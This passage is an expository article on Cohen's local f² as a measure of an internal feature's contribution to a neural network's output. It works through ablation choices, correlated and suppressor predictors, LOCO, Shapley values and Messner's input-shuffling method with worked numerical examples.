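# Cohen's local f² as a measure of one internal feature's contribution to a neural network's output

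## What local f² measures and what it means to remove an internal feature

Cohen's local f² is an effect size for regression. It gives the proportional rise in a model's squared prediction error when an analyst leaves out one predictor, or a group of predictors, and keeps the rest. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks run a test that looks similar: they disable one part of a trained network and measure how much worse its output becomes. The question is whether local f² can also measure how much one internal feature contributes to a network's output beyond what the other features contribute.

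Part of the extension of local f² to neural networks already exists. Messner (2026), in *Effect Sizes in Marketing Research*, recommends local f² to marketing scholars and suggests that it carries over to multilevel models and, "more tentatively", to neural networks. Messner (2023), in *Hypothesis Testing and Machine Learning*, had already worked out a version for a network's inputs, the columns of data that a user feeds in. Internal features are harder to handle because the network computes them from the inputs and from one another.

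### The formula and its equivalents

A regression can predict an outcome, such as pupils' grades, from several variables. Its R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error (MSE) to the variance of the outcome. R² is 0 for a model that predicts the average grade for every pupil and 1 for a model that predicts every grade exactly.

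Two regressions are nested when one uses a subset of the other's predictors. Call the predictors of interest B (the block, which may hold only one predictor) and the remaining ones A. The full model uses A and B. The reduced model uses A alone, with its coefficients estimated afresh. The psychologist Jacob Cohen defined the effect size of B, given A, as

f² = (R²_AB − R²_A) / (1 − R²_AB)

The numerator is the incremental R², the extra share of variance the model explains when B is added to A. The denominator is the share the full model leaves unexplained. If A alone explains 40% of the variance in grades, and A and B together explain 50%, then f² = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. This f² is called local because it measures the contribution of one block within a model, while the global f², R² / (1 − R²), measures the whole model.

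A more intuitive form follows in two steps. Since R² is 1 − MSE / variance, the numerator equals (MSE_A − MSE_AB) / variance and the denominator equals MSE_AB / variance. The variance cancels, which leaves

f² = MSE_A / MSE_AB − 1

In the example, the reduced model leaves 60% of the variance unexplained and the full model leaves 50%, so f² is again 60 / 50 − 1 = 0.20. Without B, the squared error is 20% higher. Cohen's benchmarks for small, medium and large effects (0.02, 0.15 and 0.35) therefore correspond to 2%, 15% and 35% more squared error.

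This form also shows that local f² has no upper limit and depends strongly on how well the full model fits. An incremental R² of 0.10 gives an f² of 0.125 when the full model's R² is 0.20, but an f² of 2 when it is 0.95, because removing the feature then triples the error from 0.05 to 0.15.

The squared partial correlation, pr², has the same numerator as f², the incremental R², but divides it by what A alone leaves unexplained, 1 − R²_A. In the example, pr² is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.167. The two are related by f² = pr² / (1 − pr²).

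The F test, the usual significance test for whether a block adds anything, also uses a rescaling of f²: F = f² · v / u, where u is the number of predictors in the block and v is the residual degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus u, minus the number of predictors in A, minus 1). If f² stays the same, F grows with the size of the dataset. *A Note on Cohen's d from a Partitioned Linear Regression Model* (Gross and Möller, 2022) gives an example using the final Portuguese grades of 649 pupils at two schools. Father's education and travel time to school account for 5.2% of the variance, and adding the pupil's sex raises this to 7.2%, for an f² of 0.0219. With v = 645 and u = 1, F is about 14.1 and the p-value is about 0.0002. The difference between girls and boys is very unlikely to be due to chance, but leaving sex out of the model increases the squared error by only 2.2%.

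### What Cohen's marks were for

Cohen wanted psychologists to work out how many subjects they needed before running a study. That calculation requires a guess at the effect size, which he found researchers had trouble supplying, so he offered benchmarks for small, medium and large effects. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) explains that he meant a medium effect to be one "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". He set a small effect noticeably below medium but not so low as to be trivial, and a large effect the same distance above medium. He says he chose these definitions subjectively. For a regression with three predictors, tested at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, his table gives a required sample of 547 observations for a small effect, 76 for a medium one and 34 for a large one.

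Researchers with a better idea of what matters in their field can ignore Cohen's marks. The randomized trial *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* planned for an f² of 0.027 on its main clinical outcomes. Someone studying a network can usually run it on as many inputs as they like, so they rarely face the problem behind the marks, which is choosing a sample size. The history of the marks also gives no reason to call 15% more error in a network "medium".

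### Clustered data: a first complication for the reduced model

The formula requires an agreed definition of the reduced model. Ordinary regression has one, but the definition is already less clear for mixed models, which statisticians use for data that come in clusters (pupils within classrooms, repeated measurements of one person). Besides the ordinary coefficients, or fixed effects, a mixed model has random effects that let clusters differ, for instance by giving each classroom its own baseline. If an analyst drops a predictor and refits everything, the random effects may account for some of the variance that the predictor used to explain.

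As a practical remedy, Selya and colleagues proposed in 2012 to estimate the variance of the random effects once, in the full model, and hold it at that value when fitting the reduced model and a null model with no predictors. The three residual variances then give R² for the full and reduced models. UCLA's guide to the method works through an example with 200 pupils in 20 classrooms, in which the outcome is a writing score and the block is each pupil's reading score relative to the classroom average. The residual variance is 21.27 in the full model, 23.14 without the reading score and 27.30 in the null model. R² is therefore 0.221 for the full model and 0.152 for the reduced model, and f² is 0.088, which also equals 23.14 / 21.27 − 1.

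The reduced model is only partly refitted. Removing the reading score changes the coefficient for the remaining predictor, the pupil's sex, from 3.82 to 4.14, but the variance between classrooms stays fixed. The UCLA guide says it is unclear whether the method suits predictors that differ between classrooms, since it fixes the variance that such a predictor might explain.

Gross and Möller (2023), in *Effect Size Estimation in Linear Mixed Models*, show how to compute f² directly from the estimated coefficients and their covariances, without R². In their artificial dataset of 1,000 observations, a two-valued predictor has an f² of 0.0018 given one other variable. Its f² rises to 0.095 when the model also includes random effects for 15 groups. A predictor's f² therefore depends on what else is in the model, so the analyst has to say what was in A.

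### Internal features and ablation

A neural network performs simple calculations in successive layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final output. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and it is the simplest example of an internal feature.

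Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. It computes how much weight each of the other tokens should have for the current one, then adds a mix of their contents with those weights to the current token's list. BERT, a language model from 2018, has 144 attention heads.

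Researchers can also look for features that do not correspond to any single component. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its strength on a given input serves as its activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, treat a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an attention head or an entire layer as something whose importance one might measure.

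Nobody can delete a column from a network as one can from a spreadsheet. Later layers expect a number in that place, and the experimenter has to put one there. Running the network with a feature's value replaced in this way is ablation, and there are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the value to 0 on every input.
- Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over some reference set of inputs.
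- Resample ablation sets it to the value that the feature had on another input, drawn at random.

Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 9 and 11, averages 10, and is 10.8 on the present input. Zero ablation replaces the 10.8 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 10, and resample ablation replaces it with perhaps 9.3. None of these replacements carries information about the present input, and Li and Janson call any method with this property total ablation. Adding random noise to the 10.8 would be only a partial ablation, because the result would still carry some information about the original value.

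*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation is closer to what happens in regression, where the intercept absorbs a dropped predictor's average and only the predictor's variation counts toward f². *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value, and the choice of replacement can greatly change a feature's measured importance.

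### Three choices that regression makes for the analyst

When local f² is applied to a network, B is the feature under study and A is the network's other features. The intact network is the full model and the ablated network is the reduced model, so f² would be the ablated network's squared error divided by the intact network's, minus 1. Li and Janson measure importance by the difference between the two networks' losses. If the loss is squared error against the true labels, f² is that difference divided by the intact network's error.

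What the translation leaves out is that regression settles three matters in advance, and in a network the experimenter has to settle them.

The outcome in a regression is a recorded variable, but for a network it could be either the true label or the network's own unablated output. Li and Janson use the unablated output and mention the label as a common alternative. The choice can change even the sign of the measured contribution. A feature that pushes many predictions in the wrong direction contributes a lot to the output, but removing it lowers the error against the labels, which makes f² negative. If the outcome is the network's own output, the intact network's error is exactly zero, so computing f² requires dividing by zero.

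Labels do not remove the difficulty when the network is very accurate. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies a transformer trained on sequences in which each term is a linear function of the one before plus a constant. Mean ablation of the first-layer heads raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper treats these errors as nearly equal and concludes that the heads are comparatively less useful. Taken at face value, the same errors give an f² of 1, almost three times Cohen's threshold for a large effect. Both errors are rounded to a single digit, so the true f² could be anywhere from about 0 to 4. The conclusion about those heads depends on whether one considers the absolute or the relative increase in error.

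The reduced regression gets new coefficients, so A may make up for the loss of B. On the data used for fitting, this guarantees that f² is never negative and never exceeds the full model's global f², since a refitted model with an intercept can always fall back on predicting the average. An ablated network normally keeps its old weights, and neither guarantee holds. Li and Janson insist on keeping the old weights because they aim to explain the network at hand, and a retrained network would be a different one. Keeping the weights also takes less computation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 account of the method, counts one evaluation per head, which for BERT means 144 evaluations, where refitting would mean 144 rounds of training.

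Even with the weights frozen, however, ablating a head in an early layer changes the input to every later component. Those components compute new values, so A changes along with B, whereas dropping a column from a dataset leaves the other columns unchanged.

A regression uses the predictors' values as they occur in the data, including any correlations between them. One can do the same with a network by recording the features' activations on many inputs, regressing the output on them, then dropping one feature and refitting. This yields a textbook local f² without changing the network. Ablation instead sets the feature's value, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* identifies this causal intervention, as opposed to observation, as the point of the method. Setting a value breaks its link with the other features, which can produce combinations that never occur in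 normal use. Even resample ablation does this, because the substituted value, though ordinary for the neuron, comes from a different input than the activations around it.

Li and Janson's ablation differs from ordinary regression in three ways. The outcome is the network's own output instead of recorded data, the weights stay frozen instead of being refitted for the reduced model, and the experimenter sets the feature's values instead of observing them.

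## Two correlated features in a linear regression

A regression with two predictors is enough to show how correlation between features changes local f². Let

Y = X1 + X2 + noise

where X1, X2 and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1, the noise is independent of both predictors, and X1 and X2 have correlation ρ. The outcome is the recorded Y, and the dataset is large enough that estimation error does not matter. Both coefficients equal 1 at every ρ, so changing ρ only changes how well one predictor can stand in for the other.

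### What refitting recovers

The full model misses only the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. To find the error of the reduced model, split X1 into a part that X2 predicts and a remainder R:

X1 = ρ·X2 + R

R is uncorrelated with X2 and has variance 1 − ρ². Putting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (1 + ρ)·X2 + R + noise

If an analyst drops X1 and refits, the coefficient of X2 rises from 1 to 1 + ρ. (A frozen model cannot make this adjustment, so it gives different numbers.) The refitted model misses R as well as the noise. Its error is therefore 2 − ρ², and

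f² = (2 − ρ²) / 1 − 1 = 1 − ρ²

By symmetry, X2 has the same f². Without either predictor, the model can only predict the mean of Y, so its error is the variance of Y, 3 + 2ρ. The joint f² of the pair is therefore 2 + 2ρ.

| ρ | R² of the full model | R² of X2 alone | f² of X1 given X2 | f² of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.792 | 0.752 | 0.19 | 3.80 |
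| 0.99 | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.0199 | 3.98 |

At ρ = 0.99, each predictor has an f² just below 0.02, Cohen's threshold for a small effect, while the pair has an f² more than eleven times his threshold for a large one. An analyst who tests the predictors one at a time and discards everything below 0.02 would discard both, and the squared error would rise from 1 to 4.98. Both individual f² values are correct, since dropping either predictor alone raises the squared error by only 2%, but each holds only while the other predictor stays in the model. Once X1 is removed, the f² of X2 rises from 0.0199 to 3.88.

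When ρ is 0, the f² of the pair is the sum of the two separate values. When ρ is positive, it is 1/(1 − ρ) times that sum, or 10 times the sum at ρ = 0.9 and 100 times at ρ = 0.99. The difference comes from variance that either predictor could account for by itself. When one predictor is left out, the other still accounts for this variance, so neither individual f² includes it.

### Suppression

Correlation can also make a predictor more useful alongside another predictor than alone. This happens, for example, if one sign changes, so that Y = X1 − X2 + noise, and ρ is 0.9. Revenue and costs relate to profit in roughly this way. Big firms have high revenue and high costs, so revenue alone is a poor guide to profit.

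The difference X1 − X2 has a variance of 0.2, and Y has a variance of 1.2. X1 has a covariance of 0.1 with Y, so alone it explains 0.1² / 1.2, or 0.8%, of the variance in Y. X2 alone also explains 0.8%. Together they explain 16.7%, so X1 adds 15.8 percentage points once X2 is in the model. Statisticians call this suppression, because X2 removes variation in X1 that is irrelevant to Y.

The f² of X1 is still 0.19, because it depends on the size of X1's own coefficient and on the remainder R, and the sign of X2's coefficient affects neither. Two predictors can therefore have the same local f² even though one explains 75.2% of the variance alone and the other 0.8%. The f² of the block does change. Here it is 0.20, which is less than the sum of the separate values (0.38), whereas in the first model it was ten times the sum.

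*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) classifies the possible patterns for two predictors. The example above is reciprocal suppression, in which both coefficients are larger in the joint regression than in separate ones (1 instead of 0.1 for X1). In classical suppression, one predictor has no correlation with the outcome. The paper gives a case in which the predictors correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.44 and 0 with the outcome. These correlations give an R² of 0.194 for the first predictor alone and 0.303 for both. The predictor with no correlation to the outcome therefore has an f² of 0.156, slightly above Cohen's mark for a medium effect.

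Dropping such a predictor makes the prediction worse, which is what f² measures, but some researchers would not call the predictor important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively requires an important feature to have a statistical association with the target. In its example, one measurement contains a signal plus a disturbance, and the other contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects to popular attribution methods because they assign importance to features like the second measurement, and the same objection would apply to f². For a study of how a network computes its output, counting such features as important seems better, because a component that cancels another component's error is part of that computation.

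Suppression is common in published regressions. *What makes domain knowledge difficult?* cites a literature review that found evidence of it in a third of the papers in psychology journals. It can also be an accident of a small dataset. *When suppressor effects may reflect multicollinearity artifacts* reports a partial correlation of 0.495 (f² = 0.32) between an object-tracking score and clay pigeon shooting after adjustment for age and years of training, which were strongly correlated. Adjusting for age alone reduced the partial correlation to 0.318 (f² = 0.11), which was no longer statistically significant.

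### LOCO and correlation distortion

The two-predictor example is linear, but the idea behind it is more general. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, analyse a measure called LOCO, for "leave out covariates". Let μ(X) be the best possible prediction of Y from all the features, with no restriction to straight lines, and let μ₋ⱼ(X) be the best possible prediction without feature j. Then

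LOCO = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

where E denotes the average over the population. This is the rise in squared error when feature j is dropped and the best model of the rest takes over. It equals Var(Y) times the incremental R². It also equals a quantity from sensitivity analysis, the upper Sobol' index, which is the variance that the best prediction still has, on average, when all the features except j are known. In the example, once X2 is known, the prediction X1 + X2 can vary only through R, whose variance is 1 − ρ².

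In terms of LOCO,

f² = LOCO / E[(Y − μ(X))²]

The denominator of f² is the noise variance, the error left by the best model that uses all the features. It is 1 in the example, so LOCO and f² are equal.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) uses the same comparison between the best model with a group of features and the best model without that group. The analyst can measure predictive performance by R², classification accuracy or several other criteria. With R², the difference between the two models is the numerator of local f².

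The words "best possible" matter when features depend on each other in nonlinear ways. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) gives an example in which X1 is the square of X2. Suppose X2 is standard normal and Y is again X1 + X2 + noise. X1 and X2 are then uncorrelated, so a linear regression on X2 alone cannot reproduce X1, and dropping X1 triples the error, for an f² of 2. A flexible model can square X2, so the LOCO of X1 is 0. Checking pairwise correlations would not reveal this redundancy. An analyst who reports an f² based on LOCO therefore has to state which models they were willing to fit after removing the feature.

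Du and colleagues also prove that an analyst can compute LOCO under squared error without refitting the model. The analyst keeps the full model and replaces X1 with a random draw from its distribution given the observed values of the other features. LOCO equals half the resulting rise in error. In the linear example, the average squared difference between the draw and the true X1 is 2(1 − ρ²), half of which is 1 − ρ². Drawing X1 this way still requires fitting a model of how it depends on the other features.

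For a linear model, Verdinelli and Wasserman factor LOCO into the squared coefficient, which they call the feature's intrinsic importance, and the part of the feature's variance that the remaining features cannot predict. They call the effect of the second factor "correlation distortion". At ρ = 0.99, the first factor is still 1, but the second has shrunk to 0.0199. They accept that the small LOCO is technically correct, but they worry that a user will see a value near zero and conclude that the outcome does not depend on X1.

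### Correcting for correlation

Their preferred remedy is to divide LOCO by the second factor. This normalised LOCO equals the squared coefficient in a linear model, so for X1 it is 1 at every ρ below 1 and undefined (0/0) at ρ = 1. In nonlinear models it often reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

The normalised version measures how strongly the prediction responds to X1 when X2 stays fixed. Unlike f², it does not reflect how much accuracy the model would lose without X1, and it depends on the units of X1. For example, recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 and its normalised LOCO by 10,000. This is a drawback for internal features of a network, because their scale is often arbitrary.

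Correlation does not affect the true normalised value, but it makes that value harder to estimate. With 1,000 observations of the two-predictor example, a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of X1 runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 when ρ is 0, and from about 0.56 to 1.44 when ρ is 0.99. Squaring the second interval gives a range of about 0.31 to 2.07.

Verdinelli and Wasserman had earlier proposed a more thorough correction, decorrelated LOCO, in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021). It is the value LOCO would have if the feature of interest were independent of the other features but the relation between features and outcome stayed the same. In the linear example, it is also 1 at every ρ.

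Computing it requires predictions for independently drawn values of X1 and X2. In half of these combinations, the two values differ by more than 0.95. When ρ is 0.99, the standard deviation of their difference in the real data is 0.14, so a gap of 0.95 is almost seven standard deviations and will practically never occur. A linear model can extrapolate to these combinations, and its predictions will be right if the true relationship is linear. A flexible model has no data there, so its predictions may be badly wrong.

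Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" because it removes one distortion but introduces other biases. In one of their simulations, one feature is close to three times the square of another, which leaves large regions without data, and decorrelated LOCO is far too small. Errors in the fitted model also affect decorrelated LOCO more directly than ordinary LOCO. The known correction requires estimating probability densities, which works worst when the correlation is strong. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO.

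Even that depends on the fitting method. In another of their simulations, the outcome depends linearly on 21 features, and standard random forests (averages of many decision trees) increasingly underestimate the normalised LOCO as the correlation rises. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely removes this underestimation.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for shared variance among the features instead of leaving it unassigned. They come from cooperative game theory, where they split a team's earnings among its members. The Shapley value of feature j is the average rise in R² when j enters the model, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

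Two features can enter the regression in only two orders. At ρ = 0.9, X1 adds 0.752 to R² if it enters first and 0.040 if it enters second, an average of 0.396. X2 has the same average, and the two averages add up to the full R² of 0.792. The f² for X1 uses only the 0.040 that X1 adds when it enters second.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, consider it a clear improvement that Shapley values give two collinear, predictive features the same positive importance, whereas earlier measures give both zero. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, defend equal shares even when one input is exactly a million times the other and its coefficient is also a million times larger. They find this reasonable because one can compute the output from either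 input alone.

The same rule assigns variance to features that the outcome does not depend on. Owen and Prieur derive that if the output is X1, and X2 has correlation ρ with X1, then X2 receives ρ²/2 of the variance. At ρ = 0.9 that is 40.5%, for a feature with a coefficient of zero. Its f² would be 0 whenever the data contain some noise. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives a similar case with three inputs, where an input with a coefficient of 0.001 receives 20% of the variance because it has a correlation of 0.9 with an input whose coefficient is 1.

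Verdinelli and Wasserman compare ordinary LOCO with Shapley values, expressed in units of variance, in four cases. The outcome is βX1 + γX2 + … + γXd + noise, each feature has variance 1, and the feature of interest is X1.

| Coefficients | Features | LOCO of X1 | Shapley value of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only X1 matters (γ = 0) | independent | β² | β² |
| only X1 matters (γ = 0) | identical | 0 | β²/d |
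| X1 does not matter (β = 0) | independent | 0 | 0 |
| X1 does not matter (β = 0) | identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

The paper gives the last entry as γ²d², which cannot be right. With ten features and γ = 1, it would be 100, but the features together explain a variance of only 81. The paper's general formula gives the value in the table, which is 8.1 in this case. The argument still holds, because X1 receives a tenth of the explained variance even though its coefficient is zero. When only X1 has a nonzero coefficient and all the features are identical, its Shapley value shrinks toward zero as more copies are added. Shapley values therefore also depend on correlation, which can raise or lower them.

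Verdinelli and Wasserman also question why a feature's importance should depend on its performance in all the smaller models, when most of them predict badly and nobody would use them. A LOCO value can be interpreted directly as extra squared error, but they see no comparable interpretation of a Shapley value. The number of smaller models also doubles with each added feature. Williamson and Feng reduce the computation by sampling these models, but the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of observations.

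Proportional marginal effects, a newer alternative, keeps the shares adding up to the total but gives nothing to a feature with a zero coefficient. With two features, it divides the explained variance in proportion to their LOCO values, so X1 and X2 would each get half in the main example. For the input with coefficient 0.001, Cho and Joseph report a share of 0.0000005, compared with Shapley's 0.20. At ρ = 0.99, the division depends on the ratio of two incremental R² values of about 0.004 each, so small estimation errors in either can change the shares a great deal.

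### Which features count as the others

An f² of 0.0199 for X1 correctly measures how much X1 contributes beyond X2, but it does not imply that X1 has no effect. If the equation describes causes, raising X1 by one unit while holding X2 fixed still raises Y by one unit, regardless of how correlated X1 and X2 are in the data.

Wasserman, with Du and Roeder, later made much the same distinction. They treat a LOCO near zero as a sign of redundancy, which an analyst needs to know about when deciding which features to keep. They propose a different measure for the separate task of attributing a shared signal to the features that carry it.

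Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, go further and require that a feature with no exclusive information about the outcome get zero importance. Shapley values do not meet this requirement. In their example of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Someone interested in unique contributions would want to discount both, but someone interested in useful predictors would not. The requirement depends on the assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others, since otherwise both copies of a duplicated feature would get zero importance, however predictive the feature was.

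The analyst still has to choose which features belong in A, the set of remaining features. If X1 and X2 are readings from two thermometers in the same room, the f² of one given the other measures what a second thermometer adds to the first. Someone who wants to know whether temperature matters should drop both readings as a block. The block's f² cannot show how the credit divides between them, so the separate values are worth reporting too.

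Without such prior knowledge, the analyst has to find the blocks in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, adding the feature most strongly correlated with it, recomputing LOCO for the group, and repeating until the group includes every feature. In the two-predictor example at ρ = 0.99, f² would rise from 0.0199 to 3.98 in one step. But a group's LOCO never falls as the group grows, and adding any useful feature raises it, even one unrelated to the rest. The informative quantity is the difference between the group's LOCO and the sum of its members' separate values.

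*iLOCO* (2025) uses this comparison to test pairs of features, subtracting the joint LOCO from the sum of the two separate ones. A strongly negative result indicates that the features are important but correlated. At ρ = 0.99, the pair in the main example scores 0.0199 + 0.0199 − 3.98 ≈ −3.94. The same comparison could identify attention heads that compensate for each other, if the heads are removed in pairs as well as singly.

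*iLOCO* interprets positive values as an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Suppression can also produce positive values. For Y = X1 − X2 + noise with ρ = 0.9, the score is 0.19 + 0.19 − 0.20 = 0.18, although the model has no interaction.

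## Messner's f² for the inputs of a trained network

Refitting a linear regression without one predictor is almost instant, but doing the same for a neural network means training a new network for each input. In the 2023 paper on hypothesis testing, Messner advises against this because training takes a lot of computation and starts from random weights. Two networks trained on the same inputs will have slightly different errors, so the gap between a full and a reduced network partly reflects random differences between training runs.

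Messner trains the network once and then shuffles the values of one input across the dataset. In a survey, for example, each respondent gets another respondent's income and keeps their own other answers. This is resample ablation applied to an input. The reduced model is the same network without retraining, and the outcome is the recorded variable rather than the network's own output.

### The algorithm

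Messner first rescales the outcome to a variance of 1, so that R² is simply 1 − MSE. The calculation then has five stages:

1. Compute the MSE of the trained network on the data.
2. Shuffle input V, compute the error again, and average it over many shuffles (50 in the examples below). Call this average MSE_V.
3. Compute a raw f² for V, which is MSE_V / MSE − 1.
4. Shuffle all the inputs, average the resulting error in the same way to get MSE_all, and compute f²_all = MSE_all / MSE − 1.
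5. Multiply the raw f² by an adjustment factor a, which is the network's global f², R² / (1 − R²), divided by f²_all.

The last two stages are there because Messner expects the raw value to be too high. Shuffling an input does more damage than leaving it out, because it gives the network wrong information instead of only taking information away. Networks also differ in how strongly shuffled data affects them, so their raw values are not comparable.

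Putting the stages together gives

rescaled f² = R² / (1 − R²) × (MSE_V − MSE) / (MSE_all − MSE)

The method therefore starts from the global f² and assigns each input a fraction of it. This fraction is the drop in the network's performance from shuffling that input, divided by the drop from shuffling all the inputs.

The adjustment factor a is one half for a well-fitted network whose errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. The predictions of such a network have a variance of R². Shuffling whole rows of inputs makes the predictions unrelated to the outcome, so the error becomes the sum of the outcome's variance and the predictions' variance, 1 + R². This exceeds the original error, 1 − R², by 2R², and a is R² divided by that increase.

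Messner computes these errors on the training and test data combined, because the R² in Cohen's formula refers to the population, not a sample. That seems to be a reason for using only the test data. A network usually fits its training data better than new data from the same population, so including the training data makes 1 − R² too small. Since f² divides by 1 − R², this tends to make f² too large.

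### Coulomb's law

Messner's first example is Coulomb's law, under which the force between two electric charges is proportional to q1·q2 / (ε·r²), where q1 and q2 are the charges, r is the distance between them and ε is the permittivity of the medium, which weakens the force. Messner generated about 125,000 random combinations of the four inputs, trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 nodes to predict the force, and ran the method on 10,000 of the combinations.

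The network's R² is 0.968 in the paper's text and 0.965 in its table of results. Multiplying each f² by 1 − R² gives the incremental R². The ranges below come from using both values of R².

| Input | f² | Implied share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Charge q1 | 8.21 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Charge q2 | 8.12 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Distance r | 9.63 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Permittivity ε | 23.17 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Sum | 49.12 | 1.57–1.72 |

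The four inputs appear to account for 157% to 172% of the variance. The total exceeds 100% because the inputs are multiplied together. They are independent, so correlation cannot explain the excess.

As a smaller example, let Y = X1·X2 plus a little noise, where X1 and X2 are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The product also has variance 1. Without X1, the best prediction of Y is 0 for every value of X2, so the model loses all the variance it could explain. It loses the same variance without X2. Each input therefore has an incremental share of 1 (ignoring the noise), and the shares sum to 2. If the noise has variance 0.05, f² is 20 for each input and also 20 for the pair.

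Local f² thus counts an interaction once for each input involved. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) states the general rule in terms of total Sobol' indices, which express the same quantity as a share of the model's variance. With three inputs, the first input's index includes its own effect, its interaction with each of the other two, and the interaction of all three. The indices sum to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if the model has no interactions. Coulomb's law multiplies four inputs, so some of its variance is counted four times.

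One can also check Messner's numbers against the law. When a quantity is a product of independent factors, each factor's true share is at least its variance divided by its mean square. This minimum is 8.33 / 33.3, or 25%, for a charge drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and 75% for the factor 1/ε, with ε drawn uniformly between 1 and 80. The two charges and the permittivity alone must therefore add up to at least 125%. The reported f² values imply 26% to 29% for each charge and 74% to 81% for the permittivity, which is about right. Messner's correction works well on independent inputs, and the sum exceeds 100% because of a property of local f², not a fault in the shuffling.

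This means that these values are not portions of a whole. Shapley values would split the interaction equally between X1 and X2.

### Cohen's marks when the error is small

All four effects are large by Cohen's benchmarks, and the smallest is 23 times the 0.35 threshold for a large effect. But the data contain no noise, because the formula determines the force exactly. The unexplained variance, about 3%, is therefore the network's approximation error, and it is the denominator of every f² in the table.

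If longer training reduced that error to 1% of the variance, the f² of each charge would rise from about 8 to about 26, although the physics would be the same. Even the small discrepancy between the two reported R² values changes the global f² from 30.3 to 27.6.

An input needs to explain only an additional 1.1% of the variance for its effect to count as large here, compared with 16.6% in Messner's second example, where R² is 0.527.

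Messner recommends keeping Cohen's thresholds for the rescaled values because they "seem to be reasonable" on the datasets tested so far, but asks for further evidence. Cohen, however, warned that the meaning of an effect size depends on its context. *Size Matters* (2022), a review of transport research, quotes this warning and reports that 86% of the studies reviewed did not discuss what would count as large in their field.

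For a network with very little error, comparing the f² values of its inputs is more informative than giving them effect-size labels. The permittivity's f² is 2.8 times that of a charge. Both values have 1 − R² as their denominator, so their ratio does not depend on it.

### The well-being survey

Messner's second example uses 25,700 German responses to the European Social Survey. The outcome is the average of two answers about happiness and life satisfaction. The network has 159 inputs and four hidden layers of 500 nodes, and its R² is 0.527. Messner reports four of the inputs:

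| Input | f² | Cohen's label | Implied share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the respondent copes on the household income | 0.116 | small | 5.5% |
| Self-rated health | 0.079 | small | 3.7% |
| Trust in other people | 0.006 | trivial | 0.3% |
| Years of education | 0.004 | trivial | 0.2% |

Because f² has no sign, Messner tests the direction of each effect separately, using plots of how the predictions change with the input. All four tests give p-values below 0.001. Messner counts the result for education as support for the hypothesis that more education goes with higher well-being, but the predictions fall slightly as education increases, which contradicts it.

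Like the sex difference in the pupils' grades, the education result is statistically clear but tiny. Messner argues for local f² more generally in the 2026 commentary, a reply to a *Journal of Marketing* editorial in which Steenkamp and colleagues urged marketing scholars to report effect sizes as well as exact p-values, but left out local f². Messner replies that much marketing research tests whether one construct adds explanatory power beyond its competitors, which is what local f² measures, and that the measure's basis in R² is a strength, especially in large samples.

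This argument is sound for regression, since f² does not grow with the number of observations as F does, but it does not establish that shuffling a network's inputs yields the same quantity. Messner's wording on this point has become more careful. The first version of the 2023 paper described a measure "equivalent to" Cohen's f², while the abstract of the journal version, Messner (2023), *From black box to clear box*, calls it "akin to" f². The commentary is also tentative.

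### Shuffling against refitting when inputs are correlated

Unlike the inputs to Coulomb's law, survey answers are correlated. People in poor health often have low incomes, for instance. The model from the previous section, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, shows how the method behaves when inputs are correlated. Suppose a network has learned this relationship exactly, so its error equals the noise variance of 1.

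Refitting without X1 gives an error variance of 2 − ρ², as before. If the analyst instead freezes the model and sets X1 to its mean of 0, the prediction is just X2. The error is then X1 plus the noise, which has a variance of 2 at every ρ. Shuffling X1 in the frozen model replaces it with an unrelated value of the same variance. The difference between the true and shuffled values has a variance of 2, so the total error variance is 3 and the raw f² is 2. Shuffling raises the error variance twice as much as mean replacement because the substituted value adds its own variation.

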